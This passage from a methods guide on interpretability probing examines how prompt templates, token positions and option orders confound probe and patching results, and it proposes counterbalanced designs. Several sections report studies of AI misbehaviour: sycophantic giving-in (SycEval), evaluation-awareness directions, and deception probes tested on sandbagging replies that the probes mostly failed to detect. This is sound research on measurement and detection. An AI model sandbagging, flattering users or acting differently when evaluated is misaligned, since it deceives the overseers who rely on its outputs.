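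*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) adjusts the probe scores instead of discarding data. A regression predicts each score from the answer option's log-probability, token count and letter, and the analysis keeps only the residual. In one set of tests that adjusted for log-probability and token count, all 16 estimated differences and their intervals stayed above zero. This approach needs a set of prompts in which the confound doesn't perfectly predict the label. If "true" is always option A, removing the effect of the letter also removes the effect of truth.

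### Adding the missing comparison

SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives in when the user objects to its answer, reports that models give in more often if the objection comes before their answer than if it comes after. In its weaker versions, however, only the early objection names an alternative answer, so the effect of timing is confounded with the effect of naming an alternative. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also names one to separate the two effects.

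The original gap then splits into two parts: the effect of naming an answer in a late objection, and the remaining difference between early and late objections that both name one. These are the results on multiple-choice questions, in percentage points of how often the model's final answer matched the user's claim:

| Model | Original gap (early minus late) | Effect of naming | Remaining difference |
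|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +31.4 | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +15.8 | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +34.4 | +14.1 | +20.2 |

In two of the three models, the remaining difference has the opposite sign from the original gap. Gupta and colleagues attribute this remaining difference to timing, but the wording still differs. The early objection is a question about why a given answer is right, while the late one is a statement to the model that it is wrong. Isolating timing completely would require another condition.

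The same method is useful for the truth probes of Poulis and colleagues. They compared the bare statement "The city of Paris is in France." with the same statement placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:", probing the final position in both cases. The two probe directions had low similarity in most layers and became almost perpendicular for simple facts. They conclude that instructing the model to judge truth changes the direction.

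They also tried two control sentences of the same length as the instruction, "Read the following sentence." and the meaningless "Green table running bright." Both shifted the direction too, though less than an instruction to judge truth. Part of the shift therefore comes from something other than the instruction's meaning. Their prompts can be arranged by what comes before and after the statement:

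| Before the statement | Probe at the statement's full stop | Probe after "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reference direction | Not tested |
| "Is the following correct?" | High similarity to the reference | Low similarity |
| Control sentence of equal length | Not tested | Mostly low, but higher than with the instruction |

In a further control (the middle cell of the table), Poulis and colleagues kept the instruction but dropped "Answer:", and the direction stayed close to the reference. Under the causal mask, the vector at the statement's full stop is the same whether or not "Answer:" follows. So even within one prompt, the direction resembles the reference at the full stop but not two tokens later. Much of the instruction's apparent effect may come from moving the probe from the end of the statement to the place where the model has to answer.

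Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop gave nearly the same direction, so the choice of punctuation mark matters little. The most useful condition still to test is the bare statement followed by "Answer:". If the direction from that condition also differs strongly from the reference, the change of position is enough to explain most of the shift.

The instruction still seems to affect how well a probe transfers. With instructions to judge truth, probes trained on one-operation and two-operation arithmetic separated true from false facts at layer 25 with average AUROCs of 1.0 and 0.96, respectively. Without any instruction, the one-operation probe still reached 0.96, but the two-operation probe transferred poorly. The control sentences also ended in "Answer:" but gave results similar to those without an instruction, so the improvement can't come from that cue alone.

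### One template with opposite effects on two pooling rules

A 2026 experiment on deception probes shows that the template can change which tokens look better to pool. A researcher trained probes on 287 honest and deceptive role-playing replies and tested them on 912 replies to multiple-choice questions. The deceptive test replies were sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. One probe used the average over the whole reply, and the other over its last four tokens.

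The researcher then replaced each test reply with a fixed sentence, "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the answer the original reply had chosen. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this changed the AUROC as follows:

| Pooled tokens | Original reply | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The last four tokens are ahead by 0.356 with the original replies but slightly behind with the fixed template. These two gaps differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), so sampling error among the test replies is unlikely to explain the difference. Correcting a formatting mistake in the training replies reduced it only to 0.395.

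The experiment doesn't show that layout alone is responsible, because the fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had justified the deceptive label, leaving the probe with little more than an answer. In earlier tests, removing only the formatting tags from the original replies had made no meaningful difference. The experiment also used only one template and one confirmation model, which came from the same family as a model used to design the test. On Gemma-2-9B, the template had almost no effect on the whole-reply probe. Neither pooling rule produced a useful detector. Three of the four scores are below 0.5, so in those cases the probes tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

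### Why a control task misses the confound

Researchers have long worried that probes learn things the model doesn't represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for one version of this problem. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be a verb and "run" always a preposition. Nothing about grammar helps with such labels, so a probe can only memorise which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

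| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP can memorise far more, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo's vectors. Ranking the layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. The first layer was slightly more accurate than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0), probably because word identity is easier to read from the first.

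Later work questioned what control accuracy measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task for every word in the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used vectors from a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

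Like the shuffled labels in the temporal study, a control task misses a template confound because random labels also break the confound's link to the label. In the prompts where "true" is always option A, suppose the control task gives each country a random label. A probe at the final position that reads the coming letter gets 100% on the real task. It gets about 50% on the control task if the final position holds little about the country's name, because the letter doesn't predict the random labels. Its selectivity is then 50 points, the most one would expect with two balanced labels. A probe on the country's name might score 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, where the name is easy to memorise, for a selectivity of 5 points. The control task would therefore favour the final position, whose accuracy the template has inflated.

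High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe is memorising, but the probe may still be using something other than the property to predict the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property.

Noël adapted the control task to mean-difference vectors for evaluation awareness. He kept the prompts and randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference, which makes the resulting direction meaningless. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because the score takes the best of many layers and counts separation of either sign. This control gives a realistic baseline but leaves the wording around each task unchanged.

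To test the effect of wording, Noël placed identical task texts in 36 combinations of evaluation and deployment framings. At the last token, directions from different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.98 when they shared a combination, compared with 0.35 for directions from different combinations.

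## Testing positions with counterbalanced templates

If a position's score might be due to the layout of the prompts, a researcher can write every item in several layouts and compare positions within each layout. Counterbalancing means choosing the layouts so that each appears equally often with every value of the property.

### Building the set

Suppose we want to find where a model represents that a parcel arrived late. Each prompt states two facts about a parcel, then asks about the delivery and offers two answer options. The design has five steps.

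1. List what the template fixes. Here this is the order of the two facts, the slot of the correct option, the words for the answers ("late" or "overdue"), and the distance from the facts to the end of the prompt.
2. Pick at least two settings for each factor and cross them with the property. Four factors with two settings make 16 layouts. With a late and an on-time version of each, every parcel appears in 32 prompts.
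3. Keep all 32 prompts about one parcel in the same part of the data, either training or test.
4. Hold out whole templates, so that the test includes layouts and wordings the probe has never seen.
5. Report the score of every position in every layout before averaging anything.

Random assignment needs fewer prompts than full crossing, but it balances the factors only on average. With 20 late parcels, the share that gets the first order averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Gilg and colleagues randomised the order of the two tasks when they measured preferences, where they had thousands of comparisons, and ran every pair in both orders when they steered.

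Multiple-choice options are harder to cross because four options have 24 possible orders. Four rotations are enough to put each option in each slot once, but rotation mostly preserves which option follows which, so a probe could still use an option's neighbours.

### An invented example with two positions

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher compares the full stop after the first fact (the middle position) with the final position, using two orders:

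```
The parcel arrived late. It weighed two kilos. Status:
The parcel weighed two kilos. It arrived late. Status:
```

The cue is the word "late", or "early" in the other half of the prompts. In the first order it precedes both positions, and in the second it falls between them. The AUROCs are:

| Order | Middle position | Final position | Final minus middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue before both | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
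| Cue between them | 0.50 | 0.92 | +0.42 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.89 | +0.19 |

Only the first row compares two positions that can both attend to the cue, and there the middle position scores 0.04 higher than the final one. The final position scores 0.19 higher on average only because the average includes the 0.50, which the causal mask would force in any model.

The average also depends on how many prompts of each order the researcher wrote. If only 5% of the prompts put the cue between the two positions, the middle position's average is about 0.02 higher than the final position's. The final position's average is higher once that share exceeds about 9%.

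With 100 late and 100 early parcels, each AUROC in the first row has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03, so a lead of 0.04 could be due to chance.

The final position scores 0.92 in one order and 0.86 in the other. Distance may explain the difference, because the cue is closer to the end in the second order. A third layout with an irrelevant sentence between the cue and the end could test this.

*Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) gives an example of how much distance can matter. It uses the last token's vector to predict how concrete a noun is, and compares the predictions with human ratings. The correlation was about 0.98 when the noun was the last word of the prompt and about 0.80 when other words followed it. The researchers attribute the drop to a bias towards recent context, but the type of token may also contribute. When the noun comes last, the probe reads the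 noun's own token or one right next to it, so the comparison changes the type of token as well as the distance. The researchers then used the prompt with the highest correlation in their main experiments, so 0.98 is a best case.

AUROC should also be computed within each layout rather than over all prompts together. Suppose late parcels score 1 and early ones 0 in the first layout, and late ones score 3 and early ones 2 in the second. The AUROC is 1 within each layout but 0.75 when the layouts are pooled, because late parcels from the first layout score below early ones from the second.

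### Keeping items together and templates apart

If the same parcel appears in both training and test data, a probe can succeed by recognising the parcel. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) guarded against this when testing whether probes could detect demographic information. They combined 340 contexts, each made of a sentence frame and a profession, trait or activity, with pairs of markers such as "man" and "woman". In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, they kept both sentences of a pair together and never used the same context for both training and testing.

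When Hai and Li split the same data at random instead of by group, the AUROC rose by at most 0.011. They attribute the small difference to crossing contexts with markers. Each context appears equally often with both labels, so recognising it doesn't help. Grouping should matter more when an item always has the same label, as a task does in a study of preferences.

Their split is less strict than holding out a template. The sentences about professions use only five templates, and the same template can appear in the training data with one profession and in the test data with another. Holding out a template would mean training on four and testing on the fifth.

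In a separate test, Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their sentences and kept 208 pairs that retained the markers. Probes still reached AUROCs close to 1, but the distance between the two groups, relative to the spread within them, fell by about half or more. For age in GPT-2 Small it fell from 18.8 to 7.6, and for gender in Qwen2.5-7B from 8.3 to 2.8. Their probes used an average over all tokens, so the experiment doesn't compare positions, but it suggests that probes at several positions could all score near 1 on one template and differ clearly on another.

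Hai and Li also trained the probe on data in which gender correlated with the kind of context (professions or traits), then tested it on balanced data. With a correlation of 0.8, AUROC fell from 0.699 to 0.615. The size of the drop is uncertain because each score came from a single random draw, and a correlation of 0.2 gave a score above the baseline. Still, a balanced test set can reveal this kind of problem even when the researcher can't balance the training set.

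Researchers can also choose a position on one template and test it on another that they wrote beforehand. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) uses a similar procedure to study how advice in a prompt can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. The researchers independently wrote a second version of the whole prompt and fixed its wording before seeing any results from it. Their misleading argument doesn't name an option letter, so the same text worked for every order of the options. The study measures answers rather than activations, but both precautions would also suit a position sweep.

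The number of templates limits the precision of such a test. If a position's accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average over four templates has a standard error of 3 points, no matter how many parcels there are.

### Training on one order and testing on the other

Holding out an order can show what a probe reads. Suppose each prompt offers a visit to a museum and a visit to a park, and the probe must predict whether the model will choose the museum. In the training prompts, the museum always comes first. The vector might represent the choice as a slot (+1 for first, −1 for second), as content (+1 for museum, −1 for park), or as both. Leaving out noise, the probe computes

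score = a·slot + b·content

In the training prompts, slot and content are equal, so the score is (a + b)·content, and the data can't determine how the weight is divided. In the swapped order, slot is the opposite of content, and the score becomes (b − a)·content:

| What the probe reads | AUROC, training order | AUROC, swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Slot only (b = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Content only (a = 0) | 1 | 1 |
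| Both equally (a = b) | 1 | 0.5 |

An AUROC of 0.5 in the swapped order could mean that the probe learned something specific to the first layout, or that the position holds information about both slot and content, and the two cancel. Training a new probe on both orders distinguishes these explanations, because only content then predicts the label.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* applies such a test at two places in multiple-choice prompts, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained probes to predict which of four options was correct, either at the newline after the last option or at the tokens of "Answer: (". The letters were in their usual order, so the first option was always A. They then shuffled the letters, left the option texts in place, and scored the same probes against two targets:

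| Position | Correct letter | Correct slot |
|---|---|---|
| Newline after the last option | Poor at every layer | Good in middle layers |
| Tokens of "Answer: (" | Nearly perfect in late layers | Poor close to the output |

With the letters in their usual order, both positions seem to hold "the correct answer". Shuffling the letters shows that the newline holds the slot and the end of the prompt holds the letter, so the better position depends on which of the two is being studied. The test set contained only about 240 science questions, but the contrast is large and appears in both models. The researchers note that they used one prompt format and that others might give different results.

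### Matching by content or by symbol

Swapping the option order complicates patching because the researcher must decide which positions in the two prompts correspond. Suppose the correct answer, "white", is option A in the donor prompt but option B in the recipient. Content-aligned patching copies the vector at the newline after "white" in the donor to the newline after "white" in the recipient. Symbol-aligned patching copies the vector at the newline after option A in the donor to the newline after option A in the recipient, regardless of the options' text.

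*When Models Decide and When They Bind* compares both methods on two kinds of recipient, one in which the letters had moved and one in which the texts had moved. The researchers patched either the whole vector or only its component along a probe direction for "this option is correct". The table gives the normalised effect on the logit of the donor's answer letter:

| What the patch copies | Llama, letters moved | Llama, texts moved | Qwen, letters moved | Qwen, texts moved |
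|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector, by content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole vector, by symbol | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Correctness only, by content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Correctness only, by symbol | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The researchers conclude from the last two rows that the correctness signal is tied to the symbol. However, the design alone could produce this contrast. "White" is correct in both prompts, so its newline should have nearly the same correctness value in both, and a content-aligned patch has almost nothing to transfer. A symbol-aligned patch marks a wrong option as correct and the right one as incorrect, which should change the answer even if the model stores correctness independently of the letter.

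The whole-vector results are more informative, because the whole vector also carries the option's text, letter and slot. When the texts move, matching by content works much better in Llama (0.70 against 0.18), but matching by symbol works better in Qwen (0.91 against 0.71). A study that used only one method could have reached opposite conclusions about how much these newlines matter in the two models.

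In another test, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* patches only the directions that the four-way probe uses. Patching them at the final position, the opening bracket after "Answer:", has a strong effect on the answer. Patching them at the newline after the last option has almost no effect, even though a probe can read the winning slot there. One possible reason is redundancy, since the newlines after the individual options also carry information about which one is correct.

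### Copying a choice between two orders

Gilg and colleagues swapped the order of two tasks to test whether the end-of-turn marker holds the choice that Gemma-3-27B is about to make. The recipient prompt offers the tasks in one order (AB) and the donor prompt offers them in the other (BA). Because both prompts mention the same tasks, a patch can't work merely by introducing a new topic.

They took 100 tasks, formed all 4,950 pairs, and ran each pair in both orders, with five trials per order. When they copied the marker's vectors at all layers, the choice flipped in 56.9% of 9,611 usable orderings. They then patched one layer at a time on 932 orderings:

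| Layer patched | Share of choices that flipped |
|---|---|
| Up to 24 | Near zero |
| 25 to 27 | Rising |
| 28 to 34 | More than half |
| 35 and later | Near zero |

The patch also included the newline directly after the marker. In a pilot, patching that newline alone had no effect, and leaving the marker out of the patch removed the patch's effect. This is good evidence that the choice passes through the marker itself in the middle layers.

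To find out what the marker holds, they ran a follow-up on 200 orderings, again patching all layers:

| Recipient | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Same two tasks in the opposite order | 84% |
| Same, but labelled Task 1 and 2 instead of Task A and B | 75% |
| Two unrelated tasks | 31% |

The first rate is far above 56.9%, so the 200 orderings probably weren't a random sample of the original ones. Renaming the labels had only a small effect, which suggests that the marker doesn't just store the letter of the chosen task.

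Gilg and colleagues attribute 31 of the 84 percentage points to a slot component ("pick whatever is in this slot"), because these flips still occur when both tasks are replaced. They attribute the other 53 points to a task component, which works only if the donor's preferred task is available.

Subtracting one rate from the other assumes that the two components' effects on the flip rate add, but each choice either flips or doesn't. Suppose a choice flips when the patch pushes it by more than 1.5 units, and the slot and task signals each push by 1. Either signal alone would flip 0% of choices and both together would flip 100%, so the 100% can't be divided between them. If each pushed by 2, either alone would flip every choice, and subtracting the slot signal's rate from the combined rate would leave 0% for the task signal.

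A more basic problem is that the slot and task signals can't both favour a flip when the tasks swap places:

| Choice in recipient (AB) | Choice in donor (BA) | Patch transfers the slot | Patch transfers the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first slot | A, second slot | B (flip) | A (no flip) |
| A, first slot | B, first slot | A (no flip) | B (flip) |

The two cases in which the recipient picks B are mirror images. Gilg and colleagues write that the two cues agree when the recipient still contains the donor's preferred task. But when the recipient lists the tasks in the opposite order, that task is in the other slot, so the cues always disagree. If Gemma picks the same task in both orders, a flip means that its choice followed the slot instead of the task it prefers.

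Part of the drop to 31% may also simply reflect how often the donor and recipient choose the same slot. When the model picks the same task in both orders, the donor's slot is always the one the recipient did not choose, so following it produces a flip. With unrelated tasks, the donor's slot would match the recipient's about half the time, unless the researchers selected the tasks to prevent this, and in those cases following it would change nothing. A pure slot signal that worked 84% of the time would therefore flip about 42% of these choices, leaving 11 points of the drop unexplained instead of 53.

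Much of this could be settled with the existing data by reporting flips separately for pairs where the model picked the same task in both orders and pairs where it picked the same slot. With unrelated tasks, the useful measure is how often the model chose the donor's slot rather than how often its choice flipped.

### A different answer for every explanation

A patch can have an effect that follows the slot, an effect that follows the content, or no effect. With only two answer options, at least two of these outcomes must produce the same answer. More options can give each outcome its own answer, as in the request-patching experiments, where Variengien and Winsor distinguished three outcomes.

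Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, did this for 22 models, using a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. One of their tasks assigns objects to boxes and then asks which box holds a certain object. They built each pair of prompts so that the patched model would name a different box depending on what the patch had transferred: the object's place in the list, the object itself, or the donor's answer. A fourth box was the recipient's own answer, which meant that the patch had no effect. They used 29 tasks with 20 entries per list, and 1,000 pairs of prompts per task. These are the shares of patched answers for three of the models:

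| Model | Place in list | Object | Donor's answer | Something else | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0% | 8.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.9% | 19.7% | 42.5% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 12.7% | 15.1% | 25.4% | 6.5% | 40.3% |

Not every task involves objects, so the "object" column covers whatever item the question uses to look up the answer. A flip rate would have combined the first four columns into one.

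The models differ partly because of how they encode position. Enouen and Galhotra divided the share for place by the combined share for the other two mechanisms. Averaged over the 29 tasks, this ratio was at least 0.59 in all 13 models that apply rotary position embeddings the same way at every layer, and at most 0.53 in all nine models that vary position encoding between layers. The two groups overlap on some tasks, so a study with a single task could have missed the difference.

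Chat templates differ in length, so the patched tokens were matched by role. The patch covered four tokens at once, namely the question mark and colon of the question and two tokens at the end of the chat template. The results therefore show what information these vectors carry together, but not which position carries it.

Enouen and Galhotra also trained probes on three small models of 665 million parameters that differed only in how they handled attention and position. At the letter of each box, one probe predicted the box's place in the list and another the object in it. They randomised the objects over the places in every prompt, so neither label helped to predict the other. For the versions trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, accuracy was:

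| Where the model uses rotary position embeddings | Place in list | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer, each attending to the whole text | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Every layer, half of them attending only to nearby tokens | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Only the layers that attend to nearby tokens | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Because the objects were randomised, the 12-point drop for place shows that the third model represents place less clearly, while its representation of the objects is intact. If hats had always been first in the list, both probes could have used the same information, and the drop would have been hard to interpret.

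Randomising the objects didn't separate a box letter's place in the list from its token position. Every entry has the form "the hat is in Box C", so the third box letter comes at nearly the same token position in every prompt. Adding filler text of random length between the entries would show whether the probe depends on the letter being third in the list or about 20 tokens into the prompt.

### What balancing leaves unsolved

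Balancing a factor removes its average correlation with the property, but the factor can still change the size of an effect or reverse it. The invented parcel example has such an interaction, because the better position depends on the order.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, provide a measured case. They changed one step in a model's written reasoning, made the model continue from there, and recorded how often the error reached the final answer. At first they had changed numbers or operators only in easy school mathematics and inserted misleading sentences only in harder tasks, so the kind of change was confounded with difficulty. They then added the missing combinations for Gemma-2-9B:

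| Change to the reasoning | School mathematics | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading sentence | 6.5% | 18.6–24.2% |

The range covers multistep arithmetic and two similar tasks. Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains, and the kind of change for only 0.8%. But the kind of change makes a difference of at least 40 points in multistep arithmetic and less than 3 points, in the opposite direction, in school mathematics. A position study should report every cell because a summary of the overall effect hides such differences.

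Counterbalancing also controls only for the factors the researcher thinks to vary. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tests several versions of a prompt on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, with Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the order of the options barely affected average accuracy (61.5% in both cases), and using numbers instead of letters raised it to 62.2%. Tokenising the space before the answer letter together with the letter raised it to 63.9%. Few researchers would think to vary how that space is tokenised, but it affected accuracy more than option order or label type, which they usually vary.

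Labels can be flawed even when the prompts are perfectly balanced. Jia and Mu first labelled the model's continuations with a keyword rule that counted words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of self-correction. Some of the sentences they had inserted contained such words, so the labels partly recorded which sentence they had inserted. When they switched to labels from a language model, the same kind of probe's accuracy on the same activations fell from 99.9% to 75.0%. They had kept all variants of a question on the same side of the split, but that couldn't correct the labels.

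Some layout changes make the task harder. In *Mind the Gap*, putting the options before the question reduced accuracy from 61.5% to 44.5%. If a probe for the correct answer does worse at some position in that layout, the model may be computing the correct answer less often. Reporting the model's accuracy in each layout makes this visible. A researcher could also keep only the questions that the model answers correctly in every layout, but this selects easy questions, and the results may not hold for hard ones.

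The final limit of counterbalancing is the amount of data it requires. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) studies features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers used three templates, four option orders and three ways of answering, which makes 36 versions of each question if fully crossed, and ended up with 1,472,694 prompts. They read the features at six positions or spans. For spans of several tokens, they took each feature's highest value, which favours long spans over the final token.

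Adding versions of the same items provides less evidence than adding new items. Hai and Li found a related problem when they split one dataset in five ways and treated the five results as independent. On pure noise, a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate gave false positives in 22% to 37% of cases. Thirty-two prompts about one parcel aren't independent either, so confidence intervals should come from resampling parcels, each with all its prompts, rather than single prompts.

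If 16 layouts are too many, the researcher can use a half-fraction design, which keeps eight of them and still balances every pair of factors. The researcher codes each factor's two settings as +1 and −1, then keeps the layouts in which the product of the four factors is +1. This design can separate each factor's own effect from every two-factor interaction, but it can't separate some of those interactions from each other. For example, it can't distinguish the interaction between fact order and option slot from the one between answer wording and distance.
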